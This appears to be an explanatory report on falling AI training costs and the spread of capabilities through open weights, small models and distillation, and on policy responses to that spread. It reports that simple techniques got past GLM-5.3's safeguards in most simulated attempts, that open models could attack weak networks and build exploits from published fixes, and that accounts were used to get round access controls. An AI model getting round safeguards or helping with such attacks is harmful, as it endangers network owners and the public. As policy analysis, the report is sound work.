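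The other saving that grows with scale came from correcting a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more data. Researchers led by Jared Kaplan at OpenAI published the rule in 2020, and it put too much into the model. In 2022 Google DeepMind's Chinchilla team found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The old rule wastes little compute in a small run and more in a large one. By 2023 the correction was worth a 3.7-fold saving in compute if developers had been following the old rule, though it is often unclear whether they were.

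The remaining innovations contributed a factor of 2.6, bringing the product of the three factors to about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their shares on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the gain. The combined gain of 3,360 is still smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.

The total is extrapolated far beyond the experiments. Their largest models had 29 million weights, and Ho notes that the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, ten thousand times less than the 2023 budgets. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter can put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held fixed at a point inside the experimental range. Researchers have also spent years tuning transformers and much less time tuning LSTMs at scale, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the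 gap. The finding that two changes produced most of the gain is more robust, since it held under all these variations.

There is some independent support for Gundlach and colleagues' finding that some efficiency gains depend on scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small models at two sizes. Scale-dependent innovations made the smaller models worse and the larger ones only about as good as the baseline, while other innovations helped at both sizes, by up to 3.5 times when combined. The share of gains that depends on scale may be larger than Gundlach and colleagues estimated. They treated mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold saving, but *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research group Forethought, cites two studies which found that the saving grows with compute and put it at 7 and 20 times for large runs.

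### What smaller developers gained

The measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. If everyone had switched to the transformer in 2018 and then invented nothing, a researcher who compared each year's largest model with an LSTM would still record rapid algorithmic progress, because the models kept getting bigger.

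A developer whose budget stays the same gets the one-off saving but not the growth that follows. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms improved about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold they would expect from better hardware. Using figures from an earlier version of that study, Forethought calculated that the requirement halved about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, compared with every 7 months for developers who kept scaling up.

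So small developers have probably gained less than the headline rates imply, but how much less depends on their budgets. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^16 FLOP costs less than a cent, while $100,000 buys about 10^23 FLOP. A group with $100,000 can therefore train at a scale where the transformer's advantage is very large. If the fitted curves hold that far, a leader spending a thousand times more gains about 14 times as much from switching to the transformer. That is a significant disadvantage for the smaller group, but a far smaller one than the contrast between 20 and 22,000 suggests.

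GPT-2 provides a rough check based on actual training costs. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimates that OpenAI paid about $43,000 to train it in 2019. Seven years later, he trained a small model, nanochat, for $73 that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year, including gains from better hardware. The slower case in the worked example assumed 4.24-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to software tuned to the chips, but presents this split as a guess. Excluding the hardware factor, the cost fell about 1.9-fold a year.

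### How much of the progress is better data?

Ho found the high estimates hard to reconcile with how similar models have remained. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10 times a year it should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Part of the explanation may be that efficiency gains grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues describe. Ho thinks another large part is data, an argument he takes from Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025).

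Early language models learned from barely filtered web pages. Developers now filter their data heavily, pay experts to write more of it, and generate much of the rest with other models. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the performance of the model it learned from while using 3% of the training compute. That figure overstates the saving, because researchers usually count the compute for the student model and leave out the compute for the teacher. Ho was not fully persuaded that data closes the gap, because studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress. Millidge himself thought that by 2025 new algorithms had begun to matter more than they had in the few years before.

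The most direct test is *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han took one public model design and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations of them, using up to 10^19 FLOP. At that scale, the newest dataset cut the compute needed 12-fold compared with the oldest, and the newest design cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both cut it about 15-fold over the whole period, or 1.57-fold a year. As in the ablations, the combined saving was well below the product of the separate savings, which would be 44-fold.

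Their 1.57 is the lowest of the main estimates, partly because the models were too small to benefit from much of what helps large ones. Patel and Han argue that the main value of better designs has been to keep huge training runs from breaking down, which does not show up as a saving in a small run. The tests also left out synthetic data and post-training, and relied mostly on easy multiple-choice questions.

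Better data may also favour different developers than better designs do. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so it gains a lot from carefully selected data. A very large model can absorb lower-quality text, and filtering too hard leaves too little to train it on. Forethought cites research in which filtering helped at low compute and became counterproductive at high compute. Many of the best-filtered datasets are public, so a small developer that loses out on new designs may make up part of the difference with better data.

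Ho's best guess is that the total training compute required falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Given the hardware trend in the worked example, that interval means the cost would fall from $100 million to $100,000 in 1.6 to 6.6 years.

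## How capabilities reach people who could not train them

Even at the fast end of Ho's range, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $100,000 in 1.6 years. Downloading or stealing a finished model, running a smaller one on cheap hardware, and training on a stronger model's outputs all take far less compute, though the recipient still needs some hardware, and sometimes much more.

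### Downloading a finished model

Anyone who downloads a model needs enough memory to hold its weights and enough chips to run it at a useful speed. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even compressed to about half a byte each, the weights would take up about 1.5 terabytes, as much memory as nearly fifty top gaming graphics cards have combined.

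A company or university can rent servers that large. An individual is more likely to pay a hosting company that runs the model and charges by the token. Hosting is already a big business. Fireworks, one such company, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. A host can turn a customer away, just as OpenAI can, but the customer can go to another host or rent servers directly.

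### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the difference in score averaged 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

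"Not significantly better" is a generous standard, because an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of statistical re-estimates of the scores. When its main score had to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points, so open models had not been closing the gap on this measure.

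The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), which used a different index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

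The lag is shortest on the day a new open model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one. Figures taken only on release days make the lag look shorter than it usually is. Epoch AI avoids this by averaging the lag over every day.

Both methods measure how long ago closed models first reached a given level, not how far ahead they are now. On Raschka's scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368. Nobody knows how long an open model will take to reach that score.

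The distance depends on how fast the frontier is moving as well as on the lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) illustrates this with data from the evaluation group METR, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete about half the time, measured by how long people take over them. Mozilla, which makes open-source software, estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind and that the length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months. Closed models could therefore handle tasks

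2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

For a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen, the time lag between closed and open models matters more than the gap in their overall capability, because the lag is roughly the time between the first closed model with that ability and the first downloadable one. Where attackers and defenders both use AI, the capability gap may matter more, since defenders with the best models could stay ahead of attackers who have only open ones.

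### Benchmark tuning and harder tests

These figures may understate the lag, because developers can train models on tasks that closely resemble public tests. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, compared results on nine public benchmarks with results on eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Epoch AI also suspects that such training inflates open models' scores. Its index also understates the lag when companies hold back their best closed models.

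Cloutier and colleagues tried to limit the problem by choosing new benchmarks for each period and concentrating, for the most recent one, on agents, which are models that work through long tasks such as programming or research. They found that open models had taken about half as long to catch up in each successive period. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the start of the agent period. But GPT-5.2 was already outscoring Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to match GPT-5.2. The time is falling with either starting model, but whether it halves depends on which one is used, and there are only three periods to compare. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on these tests, yet SemiAnalysis staff preferred Fable for their own work, partly because Anthropic had built better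 software around it.

Computer security is a harder test, because breaking into a network can require dozens of steps in the right order. On 70 tests of narrow security skills, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks, according to the newsletter *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). TechInformed reports that when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on one of these networks, it completed 17 steps on average. The leading American models averaged 28.5. Later steps are harder, so the difference in ability is probably larger than the difference in steps. In October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) put the best open model, GLM-5.3, at the level closed models had reached six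 to seven months earlier.

A model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous. The two institutes judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, with about $1,000 of compute, could use published Firefox security fixes to build working attacks before the fixes reached users.

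GLM-5.3's developer, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), built in some safeguards. But *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. Their broader point was that Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could build complete attacks, and within about five months anyone could download a model with similar abilities.

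### Fitting a model onto a gaming card

The best open models are too large for a home computer, but smaller ones are not. Developers usually store each weight in two bytes. Rounding the weights to four bits cuts that to about half a byte, with some loss of quality. Epoch AI used this to estimate the largest model that would fit on an RTX 5090, a gaming card that it priced at under $2,500:

memory needed = weights + text being processed + overhead

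The card has about 30 gigabytes of usable memory. Overhead takes 2, and the data a model keeps while it works through 8,000 tokens takes nearly 7. The rest can hold about 40 billion weights at 4 bits each, or about 11 billion at 16 bits each. Reasoning models often write much more than 8,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens, the data the model keeps takes about 15 gigabytes, and the largest model that fits at 4 bits has about 25 billion weights.

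In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one such card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The lag was about 6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, a little over 7 on two sets of difficult exam-style questions, and 12 on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with Epoch AI's warning that small models are especially likely to be tuned to benchmarks, although voters also reward style. These figures are the average distance between two trend lines, so they are not directly comparable with the four-month lag for open models of any size.

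### What small models are enough for

Whether that lag offers much protection depends on how capable a model must be to cause harm. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri of RAND, an American research institute, studied models with fewer than 30 billion weights. Puri first took the scores of more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard. The model size needed to average 35% across six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. The leaderboard closed in early 2025, so the study probably misses most of the progress made since.

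Puri then estimated the hardware needed for four kinds of abuse: disinformation, targeted phishing emails, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, including those used for sexual extortion. He based each campaign on a real case to keep its size realistic. The disinformation campaign, for instance, matched the scale of a network of automated accounts that published about 50,000 to 100,000 posts around the Brexit referendum. He broke each campaign into the text, images and audio an attacker would have to generate. He measured the load each item placed on a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, and then ran simulations that varied details such as voicemail length and image resolution.

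Most of the simulated campaigns could run on a single V100 or an Apple desktop chip, neither of which the United States restricted for export. Ten V100s, which a buyer could get on eBay for thousands of dollars, provided more compute than even the highest estimate for any campaign. Ordinary tasks such as predicting protein structures, training a recommendation system and transcribing customer calls each needed more compute than any of the campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the abuse would stop those tasks first.

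The study measured what it would take to produce the material, not whether the campaigns would work. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models this small are good enough, and the evidence he cites is uneven. In one experiment, models with as few as 7 billion weights were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and in others people spotted synthetic faces and voices only about 60% of the time. But the phishing experiment used Claude 3.5, a closed model, though he notes that smaller open models have since passed it in a public ranking. His simulations also did not cover biological weapons or long cyberattacks, where stronger models may matter more.

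### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation is mainly useful to organisations that already train models, because it requires access to a stronger model's outputs, a model of their own to train on those outputs, chips, and engineers who can run the process. It saves them from having to discover everything the stronger model's developer learned.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, examines whether smaller companies can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Ho did not expect the smaller companies to overcome this disadvantage by inventing better algorithms, since richer companies can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Copying published ideas helps both sides, and a company that copies a new method still needs perhaps three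 months to train a model with it, while the leader keeps improving its own models.

Distillation is different because it helps followers more than leaders. It also takes relatively little data. Developers can distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open reasoning model from 2025, with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Ho's evidence on the savings includes a set of smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs:

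| Model | Weights used per token | Competition maths (AIME) | Mixed maths problems (MATH) | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on ordinary maths problems but less than half its score on the science questions. Ho therefore suggests that distillation might cut the pre-training compute a developer needs by a factor of a hundred or more for a narrow set of tasks. For a broad range of tasks, he guesses that it cuts compute several-fold, enough to narrow a tenfold gap but probably not to close it. He calls this evidence shoddy because it mixes savings in data with savings in model size. The distinction still matters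 for misuse, since someone who wants one dangerous ability does not need a model that is good at everything.

Distillation has other limits. Strong reasoning usually also requires reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and followers have to build and pay for that themselves. A leader can also keep its best model private so that followers cannot distill it.

Once one company has done this work, it can pass the results on to people with very little compute. DeepSeek published the weights of its distilled models, and the largest in the table fits on an RTX 5090 when stored at four bits per weight.

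### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April, a White House memo accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

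The US government made its most detailed accusation of distillation in September. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They also listed the American models that each had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quoted the agencies as writing that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

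Ho's analysis suggests that distillation played a smaller role than the agencies' wording implies. Several-fold savings are substantial, but MiniMax and Zhipu still used much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they did a lot of their own research. In the White House memo, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

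### Chinese open models in American companies

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published an investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The companies liked these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American systems. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where they help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid the developers, so sales figures are a poor guide to how widely businesses use such models.

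The chairs worried mainly about dependence on China. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, though most of the others would be easier to replace. The chairs also argued that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. They based this partly on Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Epoch AI's wider set of security tests still put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, so the claim is better supported for building attacks than for cybersecurity as a whole.

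In August, while the committees were still gathering evidence, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026). The article quoted Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

The chairs wanted American developers to offer competitive models that companies could download and adapt. That would reduce dependence on China but also give everyone else another source of capable models. Amazon published Ergo's weights eleven days after the report. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was still about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

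## Overseeing the frontier and preparing for spread: two different policy aims

By late 2026 only a few companies could train the most capable models, but anyone able to rent a large server could run a model as capable as the best from several months earlier. Overseeing those few companies is a different task from preparing for the capabilities everyone else will soon have, and a policy designed for one can fail completely at the other.

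The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, called these frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target applies to whichever systems are most capable at the time. Those systems need more compute each year, so few organisations can build them. A policy with a fixed-capability target is meant to control a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. The ability may be extremely expensive to develop at first, but the cost of reproducing it then falls quickly.

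Toner compared this with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons, in which a small bomb required less and less uranium and lower and lower levels of enrichment. At first, governments could monitor large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to monitor anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, but she thinks AI does. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

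Training costs follow the same pattern. At Ho's central estimate, an ability that first takes $70 million of compute to train would take $7,000 four years later, even if chips got no cheaper. Individuals could afford that, so a government trying to watch everyone who could reproduce the ability would have to watch them too.

Pilz and colleagues had already drawn similar policy conclusions from their model of falling training costs. Because the biggest spenders reach new abilities first, they wanted governments to make those companies test for dangerous abilities and share what they find. Cloud companies, they argued, should check who their large customers are and develop ways to shut down harmful models quickly. They expected this oversight to address the most severe risks "at least for a time". They called the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread the critical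 period, and wanted governments to use it to prepare. One example was screening orders for synthetic DNA, which can stop someone from making a pathogen even if any model will explain how.

### Which aims belong to which target

| Aim | What a government has to follow | Effect of falling costs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing how fast AI is advancing | The best models and largest training runs | Small, as long as leaders keep spending more |
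| Limiting which states can compete at the frontier | Very large clusters of chips | Small at first, though rivals can do more with the chips they have |
| Preventing loss of control of an AI system | The frontier at first, then everyone who can match the first dangerous model | Grows over time |
| Stopping small groups from misusing AI | A particular ability, wherever it is | Large, because more people get the ability each year |

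The same tool can suit one aim and be useless for another. Toner's example is chip export controls, which cannot stop someone from putting eight graphics chips in a basement. They have a much better chance of limiting how many countries can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips in a frontier cluster. People who disagree about whether export controls "work" therefore sometimes have different aims in mind.

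Loss of control is harder to assign to either aim. Toner leaves it out of her argument about misuse because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. The first model that people cannot control will probably come from a leading developer, so it makes sense to watch the frontier for it. But Pilz and colleagues point out that even if a responsible leader recognised the danger and refused to deploy the model, cheaper training would eventually let less careful developers train the same model. The danger would then be tied to a fixed level of capability, so the leader's restraint would delay it but not remove it.

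Some misuse risks may never involve frontier models. For example, Pilz and colleagues mention that small specialised models for predicting how a virus interacts with its host could be dangerous. Neither frontier oversight nor the lag between leaders and followers gives much protection against such models.

### Can better models protect people from weaker ones?

Toner had heard people argue that the frontier is what matters for misuse too. On this view, defenders could use a GPT-6-level model to stop attacks by a GPT-5-level one, or use one generation of Claude to develop vaccines against viruses engineered with the previous one. The spread of older abilities would not matter much as long as defenders always had something better.

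This has some merit, since leaders tend to stay ahead of the models that have spread and have more chips to run more copies at once. Pilz and colleagues thought the advantage would depend on the field. Even a very good protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model had helped design. The advantage would be largest against individuals and much smaller against a state with nearly as much compute. Defenders might also need legal permission to act, for example to let an AI system make changes inside a hospital's network or read private messages for signs of manipulation.

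Computer security provided a test in 2026. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and other new frontier models sped up finding software flaws but did not speed up fixing them to the same degree. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) explain in *Beyond Glasswing* that fixes lag because developers have to test each patch in case it breaks something else, and every organisation that installs it has to do the same. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

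Cost is another difficulty. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* (2026) reports a 2025 argument by Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security that defenders may be unable to afford the best models for everything they have to protect. An attacker can afford to use one on a small part of it. Frontier models therefore seem most useful to defenders who control their own software and can update it quickly, such as large cloud companies, and least useful to a local water utility. Toner considers defensive AI one good way to use the time before an ability spreads, but not a substitute for other preparations.

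### Keeping dangerous models from spreading

If better models cannot protect everyone, governments could try to keep the weaker ones away from people who would misuse them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this policy nonproliferation and applies it to terrorists and small pariah states. For rivalry between great powers, it proposes a form of deterrence in which each side threatens to sabotage the other's most threatening AI projects.

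Their starting point is that great powers have long kept the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, even while distrusting one another. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, with a licence for each sale, a record of each transfer and inspections to check that the chips are where they should be. AI companies would protect model weights well enough to keep out terrorists and hostile insiders. Public AI services would filter dangerous requests and verify the identity of users, such as virologists, who need access to sensitive material. Countries would agree not to publish the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

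Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect these measures to work perfectly. They think security features on chips would leave fewer smuggled chips usable but would not replace export controls. They also think it is implausible that weights can be protected against the most capable states, and that public release of a weapons-capable model could be far worse than its theft by a rival superpower. Unlike a rival state, which has a lot to lose from a pandemic, a terrorist group may want to cause one.

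Toner's uranium comparison directly challenges the idea of controlling chips as if they were fissile material. Hendrycks and colleagues defend that idea partly with a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its benchmark performance. The correlation is good evidence that more compute makes a better model, but it does not show that the compute needed for a particular ability stays the same, which long-term control of chips would require.

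Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, add a political objection in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Because open models are only months behind closed ones, they think a government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict open weights and even paid access to closed models. As each measure lost its effect, officials would want another, whereas nuclear controls did not need rebuilding every few years. And if a country relied mainly on nonproliferation for its defence, one breakthrough that made training cheaper could expose it to risks it had not prepared for.

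Defenders of nonproliferation can answer that only part of their plan depends on chips. Someone who cannot get the weights of an expert virologist model, and cannot persuade a public service to help, gains nothing from a gaming card until a comparable model becomes cheap enough to train. That could still take years, and the delay is worth having if the alternative is a pandemic. Pilz and colleagues also thought that governments might have to limit the spread of abilities for which no good defence exists. But this is an argument for delay, which Toner also supports. She found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, wanted to delay open releases by a year or two and did not expect to prevent them forever. Hendrycks and colleagues, as she reads them, do want to prevent them permanently, and they do not explain how that could last as training costs keep falling.

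### Adapting to spread

A government can instead assume that an ability will spread and try to reduce the damage. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation and contrasts it with capability-modifying interventions, which change what AI systems can do or who can use them. The distinction resembles the one in climate policy between building flood defences and cutting emissions.

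Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Adaptation targets only the last three. If terrorists might use AI to attack a power grid, governments can make the attempt harder or riskier by detecting intruders earlier and cooperating to prosecute them (avoidance). Grid operators can find and repair weaknesses so that an attack is less likely to succeed (defence). Hospitals can install backup power and cities can rehearse restarting the grid, so that fewer people die if an attack succeeds (remedy).

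Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep repeating a cycle in which it identifies a risk, compares possible responses, puts some of them in place and measures how well they work. Kapoor and Narayanan use the word more broadly, for the ability to withstand and adapt to harm.

Kapoor and Narayanan base their optimism on the history of computer security. After network worms caused billions of dollars of damage, companies improved operating systems, paid people to report flaws and got better at distributing patches. Governments did not restrict computers. Automated tools that find bugs on a scale no human could match have been free to download for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the early internet was painful, that schools, hospitals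 and power grids are badly defended now, and that restricting access to the best models may help in the short run.

In biology, they rely on the fact that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill as well as instructions. Governments can monitor the materials and equipment without regulating AI. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) likewise suggests protecting the physical supply chain where people could combine models with sensitive biological data.

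Adaptation could also make open models safer to publish. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes judging a release partly by how much harm the receiving society can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable in a well-prepared society but not in a less prepared one. This view has gained support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) moved societal resilience into its own category because misuse had grown and prevention had gaps.

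The main reason for doubt is that societies may adapt too slowly. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its effects were widely understood, while an AI capability may spread in months. Some harms also cannot be undone, even if society learns from them. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that resilience has a political disadvantage too. A president can restrict a few AI companies with an order, but protecting thousands of hospitals and utilities takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, all of which the US government has recently struggled with.

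Toner concedes that her approach could fail, particularly if several threats arrived at once during very fast progress. She replies that restriction only postpones the need for these defences, so somebody has to build them either way. The argument is strong for computer security, where followers are months behind and many useful defences are known. It is weaker for an engineered pandemic, where a single failure could be catastrophic, and Toner does not apply it to loss of control.

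### Keeping the option of restraint

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) starts from the danger that adaptation handles worst. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He asks whether governments could still stop AI development if they later decided they had to, but does not try to prove that they should stop it.

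He imagines an international agreement that bans training runs above a certain size. Countries would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and let rivals verify this. People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous. His definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any that could help build, or be modified into, a system capable of catastrophic harm.

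The agreement has to prevent anyone from training these models, because running a finished one takes so few chips that inspectors would struggle to find them all. One country also could not prove to another that it had deleted a dangerous model, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and somebody may have made another before the inspectors arrived.

Barnett lists fifteen developments that would weaken such an agreement and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

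| Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient algorithms | Existing chips that nobody can track | Ways to evade monitoring of chips |
| New methods of building AI, or gains from running models longer | Chip production spread among many makers | Political influence of AI companies |
| Development of a catastrophically dangerous model | Training spread across many small clusters | States refusing inspections |
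| Release of such a model | Failure of limits on AI research | Lack of credible enforcement |
| Release of an AI system that can survive and copy itself without human help | Public dependence on AI | |
| | A more divided world, or war between the US and China | |

The rankings are Barnett's own judgements, but they point to a problem for compute governance because better training methods, unlike political decisions about inspections, can't be reversed once they are known. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if progress continued until a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

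Barnett's imagined agreement therefore restricts some AI research as well as large training runs. Inspectors might regularly interview researchers about their work. This is the plan's weakest point, because a country could hide a research programme more easily than a giant data centre, and Barnett admits it would be hard to prove that no secret programme exists. Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about emergency powers that keep growing was not about Barnett's plan, but it applies even more strongly to controls on research than to controls on chips.

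Barnett answers that governments do not have to impose any of this now. As immediate steps, he recommends tracking chips, limiting the spread of chipmaking equipment, developing ways to monitor what chips are doing, requiring AI companies to report what their models can do, and talking to China. He considers these steps relatively cheap, and none would halt AI development. He also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust.

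Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which training run will produce the first catastrophically dangerous model, so Barnett concludes that governments should act before they have clear evidence. A sceptic could reply that the same uncertainty would justify acting early at almost any time. This objection is stronger against the full agreement he proposes than against his first steps, because several of those steps would also help governments that only want to know what the leading companies are doing.

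### One adaptation buffer, from data centre to desktop

How much a society can do before an ability spreads depends on the time available. Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly see that an ability is coming and ends when the ability is widely available:

buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear forecast

Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of an ability or by forecasting it earlier. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for one ability, helping novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this.

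Computer security provides an example with dates. "The Last Ones", one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network, has 32 steps, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The network has no active defenders, and the attacker starts with access to it. Completing the attack therefore shows that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network, but not that it can take over a well-defended one such as a bank's.

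The first model to complete it was Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model that AISI had tested by June, typically got stuck around step 11. Kimi K3 later completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave 27 July as the deadline for publishing its weights, and TechInformed confirms that Moonshot published them. A model capable of completing the attack was therefore available to download about sixteen weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. However, one success in ten does not show reliable skill, and Barry's broader measure of security skills put open models further behind.

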